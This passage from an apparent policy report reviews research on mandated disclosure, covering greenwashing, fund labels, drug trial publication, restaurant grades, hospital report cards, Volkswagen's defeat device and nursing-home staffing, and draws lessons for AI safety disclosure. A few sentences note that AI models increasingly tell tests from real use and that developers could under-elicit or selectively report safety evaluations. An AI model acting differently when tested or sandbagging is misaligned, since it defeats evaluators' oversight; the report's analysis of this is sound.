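| Mandates from governments | +1.2 |
| Mandates from stock exchanges | +0.3 (not significant) |

The rise was also larger in countries with more effective government, less corruption, freer expression and a stronger civil society. The estimates imply a fall of 1.7 points where an index of free expression is at its minimum of 0, and a rise of 2.3 points where it is at its maximum of 1. Akyildirim and colleagues expected a larger effect where companies had to comply in full than where they could opt out by explaining why, but the two kinds of mandate had nearly the same effect.

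The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same increase in greenwashing adds more recorded cases where detection is more likely. Suppose a mandate raises the share of companies that mislead from 10% to 13%, among large and small companies alike. If outsiders detect 60% of cases at large companies and 10% at small ones, recorded cases will rise by 1.8 percentage points among large companies but only 0.3 among small ones. The rise would be concentrated where scrutiny is strong, even though detection had not improved. The test therefore counts against the idea that greenwashing grew mainly among companies that receive little scrutiny, but it does not rule out a general increase.

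The same goes for changes in record-keeping. Akyildirim and colleagues say these would inflate the figures for all companies alike. But if RepRisk started using more material from newspapers and campaign groups after a mandate, the companies those sources write about would gain the most entries.

Better detection alone does not easily explain the fall in recorded cases among smaller companies, which the paper's text calls insignificant but its table marks as significant. If outsiders had become better at catching greenwashing and companies had not changed, recorded cases should have risen a little or stayed level. Smaller companies may have been deterred from greenwashing, or watchdogs may have turned their attention to larger companies. It is also possible that recorded cases at large companies were growing everywhere, with or without a mandate. If so, the analysis could show a rise for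 large companies and a fall for small ones even if mandates had no effect, because it does not appear to allow the two groups separate trends.

Two further tests separate the cases by subject and by type of company. In countries that introduced environmental, social and governance reporting rules one at a time, recorded cases rose both in the area the new rule covered and in the others. Akyildirim and colleagues take this as a sign that a mandate attracts scrutiny to everything a company says. However, companies may have moved their exaggerations to subjects on which they did not yet have to report. Cases also rose, by 3.1 points, among companies that had published sustainability reports before they had to, so this rise cannot come from newcomers exaggerating in their first report.

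If mandatory figures make accusations more credible, investors should react more strongly to them. Over the three days around an incident, the average company's shares fell 0.24% relative to the national market before a mandate and 0.40% after it. For incidents that were severe, new and widely reported, which the study treats as more verifiable, the fall grew from 0.31% to 0.79%. Only this second change is statistically significant at the 5% level. Because this is a simple before-and-after comparison, it may partly reflect investors' growing interest in sustainability over those years. Investors would also react more strongly if companies' lies had become worse.

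Better detection is still the most plausible explanation for much of the rise, since a mandate gives outsiders new facts to check claims against, and they would probably use them. But the tests do not show how the number of misleading claims changed. Akyildirim and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that their results reject deterrence and that disclosure uncovers misrepresentation "rather than preventing it". The headline figure would have been the same in the example where the share of misleading companies fell from 10% to 8%.

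### Less exaggeration in Europe and the United States

Other researchers compare companies' claims with their environmental performance instead of using recorded cases. *Strategic Silence?* (Zatini, Torricella and della Porta, 2026) studies the European Union's Non-Financial Reporting Directive, which applied to large companies with more than 500 employees. A company with 510 employees should otherwise resemble one with 490, so a sharp difference in behaviour at the threshold is probably due to the directive. The paper groups companies by their 2016 headcount, which they could not change afterwards to avoid having to report, and examines their behaviour from 2019 to 2025.

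Zatini and colleagues found that listed companies just above the threshold for mandatory disclosure over-claimed less than those just below it. The result was robust when they measured over-claiming as "excess talk", the part of a company's sustainability communication that a statistical prediction leaves unexplained. When they used the gap between a company's communication and performance scores, the result was in the same direction but less precise. Companies required to disclose made fewer claims, but their emissions-related performance showed no comparable change in the short run.

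They also found no significant jump at the threshold in the number of ESG controversies, which are similar to RepRisk's recorded cases. Over-claiming could still have fallen. If misleading claims fell by a fifth while the chance of detection rose by a quarter, the number of controversies would not change (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). There may also have been too few controversies around the threshold for the study to detect a change. A comparison at 500 employees is also weak evidence about the largest companies, which accounted for the whole rise in Akyildirim's data.

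Critics called the directive weak in substance and easy to manipulate for the sake of reputation, according to SDA Bocconi, a business school in Milan. The EU replaced it with a stricter directive that requires outside assurance of the reports, and then in 2026 raised the thresholds for mandatory reporting to 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, according to Fusellato (2026) of the consultancy Grant Thornton. Researchers may therefore soon be able to study what happens when companies with between 500 and 1,000 employees that used to report no longer have to. If the duty restrained their claims, some of the exaggeration should return.

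In the United States, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires large emitters to report their emissions to the government, which publishes them. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Does mandatory greenhouse gas emissions reporting program deter corporate greenwashing?*, followed 2,731 listed companies from 2007 to 2022 and found a notable fall in greenwashing after the program began. Companies made fewer inflated claims and improved their actual ESG performance. Greenwashing fell more among larger and more profitable companies, and those that invested more in environmental innovation.

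Luu and colleagues find that greenwashing fell most at large companies, while Akyildirim and colleagues find that recorded cases rose most there. These results can both be true, because large companies attract more scrutiny, which gives them more reason to be careful and also makes outsiders more likely to catch them when they are not. Akyildirim and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Grewal, Richardson and Wang in which greenwashing fell after Britain made carbon reporting mandatory. Britain is one of the 27 countries in which Akyildirim and colleagues study mandates.

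Akyildirim and colleagues count the United States as a country without a mandate, although the largest American emitters were reporting their greenhouse gases for much of the period. American companies make up about a third of the control group, so the comparison would be distorted if this reporting changed how often outsiders caught them greenwashing. Leaving the United States out raises the estimated increase from 1.0 to 1.5 points, so American companies do not explain the result.

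The improvement that Luu and colleagues report should be read with some caution. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied power plants under the same American program. Plants that had to report cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7%, and the effect was stronger at plants owned by publicly traded companies. But companies that owned both reporting and non-reporting plants shifted emissions between them to lower the figures they disclosed, so their reported emissions improved more than their total emissions. AI developers could similarly move risky uses to systems outside a disclosure law if it covered only models above a certain size or only publicly released models.

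### Different measures, different answers

These studies all measure misleading claims indirectly, through proxies that a mandate can change without making any company more or less honest.

| Measure | What counts as greenwashing | What else a mandate could change |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | A public accusation that a company misled people | Outsiders catch more of the claims that companies were already making |
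| Disclosure score minus performance score | A company reports more than its performance seems to justify | Companies report more because they have to |
| Excess talk | A company communicates more about sustainability than a statistical model predicts | Companies drop true claims as well as false ones |

Researchers often measure greenwashing as the gap between a company's disclosure and its performance, because data companies sell scores for both. They put the two scores on a common scale, where zero is average and one is a standard deviation above average, and subtract performance from disclosure. This measure can make an honest company look like a serious greenwasher. For example, a steelmaker that publishes complete and accurate figures about its very high emissions might score +1 for disclosure and −1 for performance, which gives it a gap of +2.

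This kind of error may be common. Katrin Hummel and Emira Jasari found, in a study summarised in WU Vienna's *From Greenwashing To True Responsibility*, that companies with higher greenhouse-gas emissions voluntarily disclosed more about them. If that is generally true, the measure will tend to penalise heavy polluters for being forthcoming. The finding is an exception to the rule that companies hide bad news, perhaps because investors and campaigners press the heaviest polluters hardest. Hummel and Jasari found no relationship between emissions and the amount of mandatory disclosure. This is roughly what one would expect of a working mandate, under which clean and dirty companies must report alike, although the university presents it as a weakness of the mandates.

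A standardised gap also cannot show whether companies as a whole have become more honest. Both scores are scaled to average zero, so the average gap is always zero too. If every company halved its exaggeration in the same year, the measure would not change. It can only show whether companies under a mandate moved relative to others, which is how studies comparing the two groups use it.

Measures that subtract a company's performance from its claims would be harder to build for AI safety. Greenhouse gas emissions are measured in tonnes, using agreed estimation methods, but there is no accepted scale for how dangerous a model is. Safety benchmarks might serve as one, but they often disagree or track general capability. Researchers evaluating an AI disclosure law will probably have to rely on recorded cases or check individual claims by hand.

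### Did investors notice?

A claim may become more truthful without leaving its readers better informed, and the best evidence on this comes from investment funds. Since March 2021, the EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) has required funds to classify themselves under one of three of its articles. Article 9 funds have sustainable investment as their objective, Article 8 funds promote environmental or social characteristics, and Article 6 funds have no sustainability focus.

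Allcott, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Regulating Greenwashing*, compared the flow of investors' money into these funds before and after the regulation. Smeets, a co-author, summarises the results in *The Limited Effects of Regulating Greenwashing*. About 7% of funds initially chose Article 9, 57% Article 8 and 35% Article 6. The labels were broadly accurate, since Article 9 funds held companies with the lowest carbon emissions and Article 6 funds held those with the highest. Yet the labels had no economically meaningful effect on where investors put their money. The funds' portfolios hardly changed either, and any gradual improvement seems to reflect wider market trends.

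Investors do seem to care about sustainability, since funds that marketed themselves as sustainable attracted more money both before and after the regulation. Allcott and colleagues give two other reasons why the labels had little effect. First, investors learned little from the labels because they could already tell how green a fund was from its name and stated mandate. Second, the labels were hard to understand. Many funds displayed only the article number, and in a survey, ordinary investors were confused about what the numbers meant. In an experiment, the labels alone barely affected how people invested, but adding a clear explanation shifted significantly more money to sustainable funds.

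Other researchers have found that the same regulation did affect investors. *Regulating ESG disclosure* (Emiris, Harris and Koulischer, 2026) used detailed data on who holds which fund and found that funds with stricter disclosure duties attracted significantly more money and made their portfolios greener. An earlier study, *The power of ESG transparency* (2022), found that money flowed into Article 8 and 9 funds in the first four months, and that EU funds raised their ESG scores more than funds elsewhere did.

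The early study covers too short a period to settle the question. The two 2026 papers do disagree, but their detailed findings are more compatible than their main conclusions. Emiris and colleagues find the largest inflows at funds whose greenness had been most uncertain before the regulation, and a stronger response from institutions than from households. Allcott and colleagues attribute the weak response to labels that contained little new information and confused ordinary people. Both papers therefore imply that disclosure works when it gives readers new information they can understand. A duty to publish AI test results would provide new information, because outsiders often cannot learn the results in any other way. However, the results may be hard to understand, since a score on a biology benchmark means even less to most people than "Article 8".

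The EU's disclosure rules for funds had mixed effects on greenwashing. In *Does the EU sustainable finance disclosure regulation mitigate greenwashing?*, Abouarab, Mishra and Wolfe measured greenwashing by how much a fund reduced the carbon in its portfolio relative to the money it took in. By this measure, greenwashing fell among Article 9 funds, but not significantly among Article 8 funds, which were eight times as numerous when the regulation took effect. The regulation may have restrained the funds that made the strongest claims but had little effect on most of the others.

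### When stricter disclosure increases pollution

Disclosure may harm the environment even if investors understand it and act on it. *Climate Disclosure* (Perusset, 2025) models a clean company and a more profitable dirty one. Investors dislike holding shares in a polluter, some much more than others, but they are not sure which company is which. Stricter disclosure makes this clearer. The dirty company can switch to a cleaner technology at a cost, and its manager does what is best for its average shareholder.

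A simplified example shows how strict disclosure can discourage a company from adopting cleaner technology. Five investors have equal amounts of money, and their dislike of pollution is rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. When disclosure is vague, the four who mind pollution least hold shares in the dirty company, and their average dislike is 2.5. When disclosure is strict, investors 3 and 4 sell, and the average among the remaining two is 1.5. If the company adopts the cleaner technology only when the average is at least 2, it does so under vague disclosure but not under strict disclosure.

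Strict disclosure has also made the dirty company smaller, so total pollution may rise or fall. If the old technology produces 1 unit of pollution for each investor's money and the cleaner technology produces 0.4, the company pollutes 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 units under weaker disclosure, where it is large and uses the cleaner technology. Under stricter disclosure, it is small and uses the old technology, so it pollutes 2 × 1 = 2 units, a quarter more. If the cleaner technology produced 0.6 units instead, stricter disclosure would reduce pollution from 2.4 units to 2.

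Stricter disclosure also makes each remaining shareholder value the cleaner technology more, because they are more certain that their company pollutes. But this doesn't make up for the loss of concerned shareholders when investors' dislike of pollution is spread evenly and they expect the company to keep its old technology. In that case, Perusset's equations imply that the most the company would pay to switch is proportional to π/(2π − 1), where π is the chance that disclosure identifies the polluter correctly. This ratio falls from 1.5 when π is 75% to 1 when disclosure is perfect.

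Perusset also tests the idea with data on when countries introduced ESG mandates. After a mandate, institutional investors held a smaller share of polluting companies. Companies obtained fewer green patents, spent less on research and tended to emit more, and these effects were stronger at the more polluting ones. Their cost of capital did not rise, so a lack of money does not explain these changes well. But green patents are an imperfect measure of investment in cleaner technology, and other studies contradict the result on emissions. Akyildirim and colleagues cite Downar and colleagues (2021) and Fiechter and colleagues (2022), who reported that European mandates led companies to cut carbon emissions and strengthen their social and environmental efforts.

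The mechanism works only if owners care about harm to others and leave when they learn of it. It could operate at an AI developer if cautious investors or employees left after a bad safety report and less concerned ones stayed. It does not apply where a regulator can act on the report directly.

### More honest, or only quieter?

Zatini and colleagues found that companies under a duty to report claimed less, while their emissions performance did not change. They interpret this to mean that disclosure restrains exaggeration first and may change operations later, though their data do not yet show a change in operations. Even without one, a company that stops exaggerating its environmental record is making statements that are closer to the truth.

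Fewer claims may also mean less information. Suppose a company makes ten sustainability claims, six true and four misleading, and cuts them to five after a mandate. If it drops all four misleading claims and one true one, all its remaining claims are true. If its lawyers tell it to say less about everything, it may drop two misleading claims and three true ones. Two of the remaining five are then misleading, the same 40% as before, and the public has lost three facts. Measuring only how much the company says would give the same result in both cases.

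Companies have reasons to withhold favourable facts. Any environmental claim can attract a lawsuit or a campaign, so some companies with good records avoid the risk by not publicising them, a practice known as greenhushing. Funds may behave similarly. *The Effect of Environmental Preferences on Investor Responses to ESG Disclosure* shows that some funds can do best by overstating how green they are and others by understating it, and gives evidence that both happen.

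In late 2022, after supervisors began to look more closely, many European funds downgraded their own labels from Article 9 to Article 8. It is unclear whether this reduced greenwashing. The labels became more accurate if these funds had never met the Article 9 standard, but investors lost a true signal if the funds met it and feared they couldn't prove it. The downgrades could also raise the average quality of the remaining Article 9 funds without any fund changing its investments, because the average goes up when the weakest funds leave. Investors hardly reacted to the downgrades, according to Smeets.

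When a company stops making voluntary claims, the public loses less information under a mandate because the company must still publish the required figures. A manufacturer that stops calling itself green but reports its emissions accurately leaves its readers better informed. The risk is greater for subjects the mandate does not cover, where a voluntary claim may have been the only information available. AI developers, for example, could stop candidly discussing dangers that no law mentions in their system cards.

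To tell whether companies became more honest or just said less, researchers would have to check whether the evidence contradicted each claim that companies dropped. Neither Zatini's measure of excess talk nor the RepRisk database allows this. Luu and colleagues come closest to showing more than companies saying less, since the American companies in their study both moderated their claims and improved their performance. But emissions shifted between power plants, which casts some doubt on how much of that improvement was real.

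## What happened when other industries had to publish test results?

Researchers who study sustainability reports rarely know the facts behind a company's claims. In some other industries, researchers do know the facts, either because a regulator held the full test results or because somebody could repeat the measurement. Drug companies, restaurants, hospitals, carmakers and nursing homes have all had to publish results that resemble AI evaluations in some way. Publication made some of these results more truthful, but organizations in every one of these industries also found ways to look better than they were.

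### Drug trials before the duty to publish

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States tests it on patients and submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must register the trials with the agency beforehand, state exactly how it will measure success, and later hand over the raw data, so it cannot submit only the best results. But doctors mostly learn about trials from medical journals, and until 2007 no federal law required companies to publish their results.

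In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all. They compared the FDA's verdict on each trial's main result with the impression that a journal article gave of it.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive against the FDA's verdict | No article |
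|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 51 antidepressant trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) to be positive. The drugs still beat a placebo on average in the FDA's data, but the articles made their effect look about a third larger. Turner and colleagues could not tell how often companies had withheld results and how often journals had rejected them.

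Each of the 11 misleading articles covered a trial that had failed on the main outcome the company had named in advance, and presented a favourable result on another outcome in its place. Nine of the 11 left out the planned result altogether. This is easy because trials measure many things, and a useless drug can look good on one of them by luck, just as an unsafe model can on one of ten safety tests. An AI developer could do the same with a safety evaluation by deciding after the test which score counts.

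Turner's study is about how well drugs work, but companies have also hidden harm. SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts among them, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an article from the magazine Undark reprinted by The Good Men Project.

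### More accurate articles after the law

The FDA Amendments Act, which Congress passed in 2007, covers most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest stage. The sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) must register it on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, before enrolling patients. It must later post a summary of the results there, normally within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. Registration directly addresses the problem in Dye's model, because outsiders can see that a trial exists before anyone knows the results.

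*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compared trials of 37 drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions from before and after the disclosure law. Companies had posted results in the registry for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law and for all 41 that it covered. Journal articles also became more accurate, although the law does not regulate them. Of the 29 earlier trials that the FDA did not consider positive, 10 never appeared in a journal and 7 appeared with a misleading interpretation. All six of the later trials that the FDA did not consider positive appeared in a journal, one of them with a misleading interpretation.

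Six trials is a very small sample, but other studies found similar results. In *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration, publication, and outcome reporting*, Phillips, Desai and colleagues (2017) found that the share of articles that agreed with the FDA reviewer rose from 84% to 97% for heart disease and diabetes drugs. All these studies examine drugs that the FDA approved, so they cannot show what happened to trials of drugs that failed, which companies may be even less willing to publicise.

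Antidepressants allow the closest comparison over time. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2008 analysis on 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% of negative trials of the older drugs. The articles exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by about half as much as earlier articles had exaggerated the older drugs' effect.

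Six of the other eight negative trials were never published. The last two, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, were published only in a joint article that pooled their patients. Neither trial had succeeded on its main outcome. Pooling alone would not have produced a significant result, but the article also changed the statistical method for handling patients who had dropped out, and the combined result became significant. The abstract gave the combined result, while the article reported the two failures on the fifth page of its results section.

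The trial list in the 2022 paper suggests that registration mattered. Eight of the 15 negative trials have a registry number, and six of those were accurately reported in an article, compared with one of the seven without a number. This is only a hint, because the unregistered trials may be older, from a time when companies hid more.

None of the studies has a control group of countries or companies that the law didn't cover. Medical journals had also begun refusing unregistered trials in 2005, and by then patients were suing drug companies and the press was reporting on hidden results. Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to credit the new rules with a major role, but acknowledge that much of the improvement might have happened without them. That seems fair. Even so, these studies measure what legislators want to know about AI more directly than any of the sustainability research does,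 because they compare each public claim with a fuller record of the same test.

### A deadline that sponsors could ignore

The law lets the FDA fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day that a trial's results are late. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked the 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019 under the detailed rules that took effect in 2017. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and for 64% when late results are included. Compliance had stopped improving in July 2018. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and organisations with many trials did far better than those with few. The US government did worst as a sponsor, with 31% of its trials reported on time.

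Sponsors' different incentives may help explain why these figures fall short of the perfect record that Zou and colleagues found. Every trial in Zou's sample supported a successful application to the FDA, and the company behind it had good reason to stay on good terms with the agency. Many of the sponsors in DeVito's sample were small or academic, and may never ask the FDA for anything. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*, an article by a campaign group, argues that universities seldom conceal results deliberately and that academics gain little from writing up a treatment that did not work. Some sponsors do appear to have evaded the deadline by leaving finished trials marked "ongoing" in the registry, though this claim comes second-hand, from an earlier study that *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology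 Randomized Controlled Trials* cites.

DeVito and colleagues attribute the poor compliance to a lack of enforcement. A year's delay could cost a sponsor $3.65 million, but the FDA has never fined anyone, so the expected penalty has been close to zero. TranspariMED counts eight formal warning letters from the FDA in all. The Good Men Project reports that the agency could have claimed more than $120 billion in fines, an estimate from an online tracker that DeVito helps run.

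In March 2026 the FDA tried a milder approach, emailing more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. It announced that an internal analysis had found no results for 29.6% of the studies that the law very likely covered. It has since sent formal letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). TranspariMED, which had suggested the emails, expects them to prompt the release of hundreds of missing results, because similar reminders worked in Europe. DeVito worries that the emails will be a one-off.

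A widely used independent tool estimates that 21.5% of required results are missing, well below the FDA's figure. The estimates differ partly because it is hard to determine which trials the law covers. The FDA has to review each trial's files, and the registry keeps some of the relevant facts confidential, such as whether a trial is part of an application for a new drug. DeVito's team had to exclude trials whose coverage depended on that fact.

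In other respects the law made outside checks easier. It holds sponsors to what they entered in the registry, even if the entry is wrong or out of date, so anyone can download the entries and list the late trials by name. In 2019 the share of missing results was 36%. If the newer estimates are comparable, many sponsors have eventually reported without being fined. But Jennifer Miller of Yale, who ranks drug companies on transparency, thinks reporting may be getting worse.

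### Restaurant grades and a disputed success

Drug companies run their own tests, but restaurant hygiene is tested by the government, which ought to remove the main source of bias. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards in January 1998, soon after a television station filmed dirty kitchens with a hidden camera. County inspectors score each restaurant out of 100, and the restaurant displays an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 or a C for 70 to 79.

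*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, found that restaurants' hygiene scores rose after the cards were introduced, and that their revenue became more dependent on hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. For years this was the standard example of successful disclosure.

Daniel Ho questioned restaurant grading in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which draws on more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. In San Diego nearly every restaurant had an A, so diners learned almost nothing from the grade. In New York a restaurant's score on one inspection barely predicted its score on the next. Grading also left inspectors less time for the more hazardous restaurants, because they had to make second visits and handle disputes about grades.

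Letter grades invite this kind of inflation. A restaurant with 89 points will argue hard for the extra point that earns an A, and an inspector can avoid a quarrel by granting it. In Los Angeles, scores bunched just above the cutoff for an A after grade cards came into use. AI developers have a similar reason to interpret borderline scores favourably when a safety framework attaches consequences to a threshold, and they usually assess their own systems.

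Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the health effect in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and improved methods, and it did not hold up. California's largest recorded salmonella outbreak had struck the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced. When it ended, illness fell in Los Angeles, but it also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, and the original method produces the same "effect" there. The remaining evidence is the rise in hygiene scores, but these are assigned by inspectors who may have been grading generously. An AI disclosure law introduced soon after a scandal will be similarly hard to evaluate, because things often improve after an unusually bad year whether or not a law has passed.

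### Hospitals that choose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, first by hospital and later by surgeon. Hospitals reported the data, and the states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients had been, so that hospitals would not look bad for taking the hardest cases.

The adjustment for patients' risk can only use what is in the records, and surgeons know more than the records contain. Suppose a hospital operates on 80 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 frail ones, of whom 10% die, and the records don't show which patients are frail. Its death rate is 3.6%. If it turns away half of the frail patients and treats ordinary ones instead, the rate falls to 2.8%, even though its surgeons' skill hasn't changed.

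Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite looked for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used national records from Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, from before and after the report cards, with other states as a control group. They also compared bypass patients with everyone who had suffered a heart attack. Hospitals choose whom to operate on but have little control over who has a heart attack, so the heart attack group shows how patients as a whole fared, including those whom surgeons avoided.

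Bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, a sign that providers were selecting healthier patients. The report cards also made severely ill patients more likely to go to the hospitals best able to treat them. Overall, though, treatment cost more and sicker patients had worse outcomes. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

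New York's death rate for bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992 (Hannan and colleagues, 1994). Sceptics replied that hospitals had begun to record more illnesses in the same kind of patient, which lowers the adjusted rate even if care doesn't improve. Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that the recorded share of bypass patients with chronic lung disease had more than doubled in two years. But Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that unadjusted deaths among Medicare patients, which don't depend on how hospitals record illnesses, also fell faster in New York than in the country as a whole (by 33% against 19%). They found no sign that New York's patients had to go elsewhere for surgery. Some surgery probably did improve. The remaining dispute is about what happened to the patients whom surgeons turned down, because death rates for operations don't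 count them.

An AI developer chooses the prompts for a test, much as a doctor might choose which patients to treat. If it drops the hardest attempts to get around its safeguards because they seem unrealistic, the refusal rate rises even though the model hasn't changed.

### Cars that do best in the laboratory

Carmakers have to publish each model's fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions. In Europe, the figures long came from a fixed driving cycle in a laboratory, which the carmaker ran itself under supervision or paid a testing firm to run. Every car took the same test, but the rules gave carmakers much freedom in preparing the car, such as choosing a light version, pumping the tyres hard and fully charging the battery beforehand.

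The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared cars' official fuel consumption with what drivers used, based on leasing companies' records and websites where motorists log their refuelling. Its *From Laboratory to Road* reports cover about a million cars. Real consumption was less than 10% above the official figure in 2001 and about 40% above it by the mid-2010s. Over that period, tax rates and emission limits had come to depend on the official figure, but much of the official improvement did not occur in everyday driving.

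All of this may have been legal, and it is the closest parallel to elicitation in AI testing. A carmaker that wants a low emissions figure gives the car as much help as possible, while a developer that wants a low score for dangerous abilities can give the model as little help as possible. Both can then accurately report the result of a recognised test.

Volkswagen went further and cheated. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, funded by the same organisation, drove three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment in the boot, and they published the results the next year. The sponsors had hoped to show how clean American diesels were, and the researchers were not looking for fraud. The BMW mostly kept within the limit for nitrogen oxides. The Volkswagen Jetta exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and the Passat by 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory.

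California's air regulator repeated the tests and kept asking questions. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and a recall that failed to fix the problem. It confessed in September 2015, after the authorities made clear that they would not approve its models for the next year. The cars' software detected the official test from clues such as a steering wheel that did not turn, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

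A better laboratory test would not have caught this software if the software could still recognise the test. The researchers caught it by measuring under conditions that it did not recognise as a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which creates a related problem for evaluators even when developers are honest.

Europe has since adopted a more realistic laboratory test, and new cars now carry a device that records the fuel they burn. The European Commission published its first report on these records in 2024. Real emissions from petrol and diesel cars were about 20% above the official figures, a smaller gap than before. Those from plug-in hybrids were three and a half times the official figures, because the test assumes that owners charge them far more often than they do.

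### Staffing figures that nobody checked

Since 2008 the US government has rated nursing homes from one to five stars on a public website. One part of the rating comes from government inspections. For years another part, the number of nurses and aides per resident, came from a form that each home filled in, covering the two weeks before its yearly inspection. Nobody routinely compared the form with other records. A home could raise its rating by hiring temporary staff around the expected inspection date, or by overstating its staffing on the form.

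A 2010 law required the government to collect nursing home staffing data from payrolls, which auditors can check. Homes had to submit the records from 2016, and the government's star ratings used them from April 2018. That summer, Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News analysed the change and found that seven in ten homes had lower staffing in the payroll records than in their own earlier reports. The average fall was 12%. The government lowered about 1,400 homes to one star for staffing because they had gone too many days without a registered nurse or had not supplied usable records.

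The daily records also showed changes in staffing that the old form could not. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019) found that staffing varied widely from day to day, dropped at weekends and rose around inspections. A home could therefore report its best two weeks truthfully and still mislead families about its usual weekend staffing.

Payroll records corrected only the part of the rating they covered. Homes still reported residents' injuries themselves. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) compared these reports with Medicare's hospital bills and found that homes had reported just 57.5% of the falls that caused a major injury. In both cases, the best check on a home's claims was a record that someone kept for another purpose and had reason to keep accurately. AI developers also keep records of this kind, such as logs of every test run and the computing time it used.

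### Do readers have to read it?

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Ben-Shahar and Schneider dispute legislators' usual justification for disclosure, that better information helps people make better choices. For disclosure to work, legislators must identify the right information, companies must present it properly, and people must notice, read, understand and use it. Each of these steps commonly fails. A single notice may seem reasonable, but people receive dozens, and nobody has time to study them all. Many readers lack the knowledge to understand them, and many would rather not make the decision at all. Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not think simpler forms would fix this. They think legislators keep choosing disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people, and it can take the place of rules that would do more.

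The hospital report cards fit this description well. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed heart specialists in Pennsylvania, who advise patients on where to have surgery, and 87% said the state's guide had little or no influence on their recommendations. If specialists ignored it, few patients can have used it. Nursing-home star ratings fit less well. Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016) found that after the ratings began, one-star homes typically lost about 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained more than 6%. Families could evidently use this simple rating, even though part of it was wrong.

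Disclosure can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had seen the jar up close sent each of them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers who profited from high estimates suggested figures about $4 higher when this conflict of interest was disclosed than when it was kept secret. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the increase, and they ended up worse off than those who weren't told.

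Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. The advisers may also have felt that a warning entitled them to give biased advice, which psychologists call moral licensing. A developer that writes "our tests have important limitations" at the top of a system card might likewise feel freer to exaggerate further down. However, the experiment tested a warning about motives, which is different from publishing a test result. A published score is at least relevant to what the reader wants to know, whereas learning that an adviser is biased does not tell anyone what the jar is worth.

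Disclosure often works even when ordinary people don't read it, which gives its supporters a good reply to the general critique. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman review the evidence in *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (2014) and find that having to publish can change how companies behave even when the public pays little attention. Companies may overestimate how many people are looking, or may not want an embarrassing number in print. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) showed something similar for conflicts of interest. Unlike the advisers with the jar of coins, the advisers in their study could choose whether to have a conflict, and those who knew they would have to disclose it avoided it more often, so that they had nothing to declare.

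A few experts can also read disclosures on everyone's behalf. Hardly any patients look up trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, but DeVito's team downloads the whole registry and publishes each sponsor's record. A handful of engineers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection to long and technical documents is much weaker for these readers, who want the details and are trained to use them.

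One weakness of the reply is that a company responding to a published number will do whatever improves that number. Publication gave New York's surgeons a reason to operate better, but also to decline frail patients, since either could improve their figures. Experts can correct for this only if they can see more than the number, as researchers could with the FDA's files and the payrolls.

AI evaluation lacks several features that helped in these industries. Developers usually run their own tests, as drug companies do, but unlike drug companies they seldom have to specify the main outcome in advance. No AI test is as standardized as the old European driving cycle, which was itself a poor test. Outsiders can examine a released model, as the engineers in West Virginia examined a car, but they usually get only the version with its safeguards on, and the developer can change it from week to week.

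| | Who tests | Is the test standard? | Can anyone check the results? | Who acts on them |
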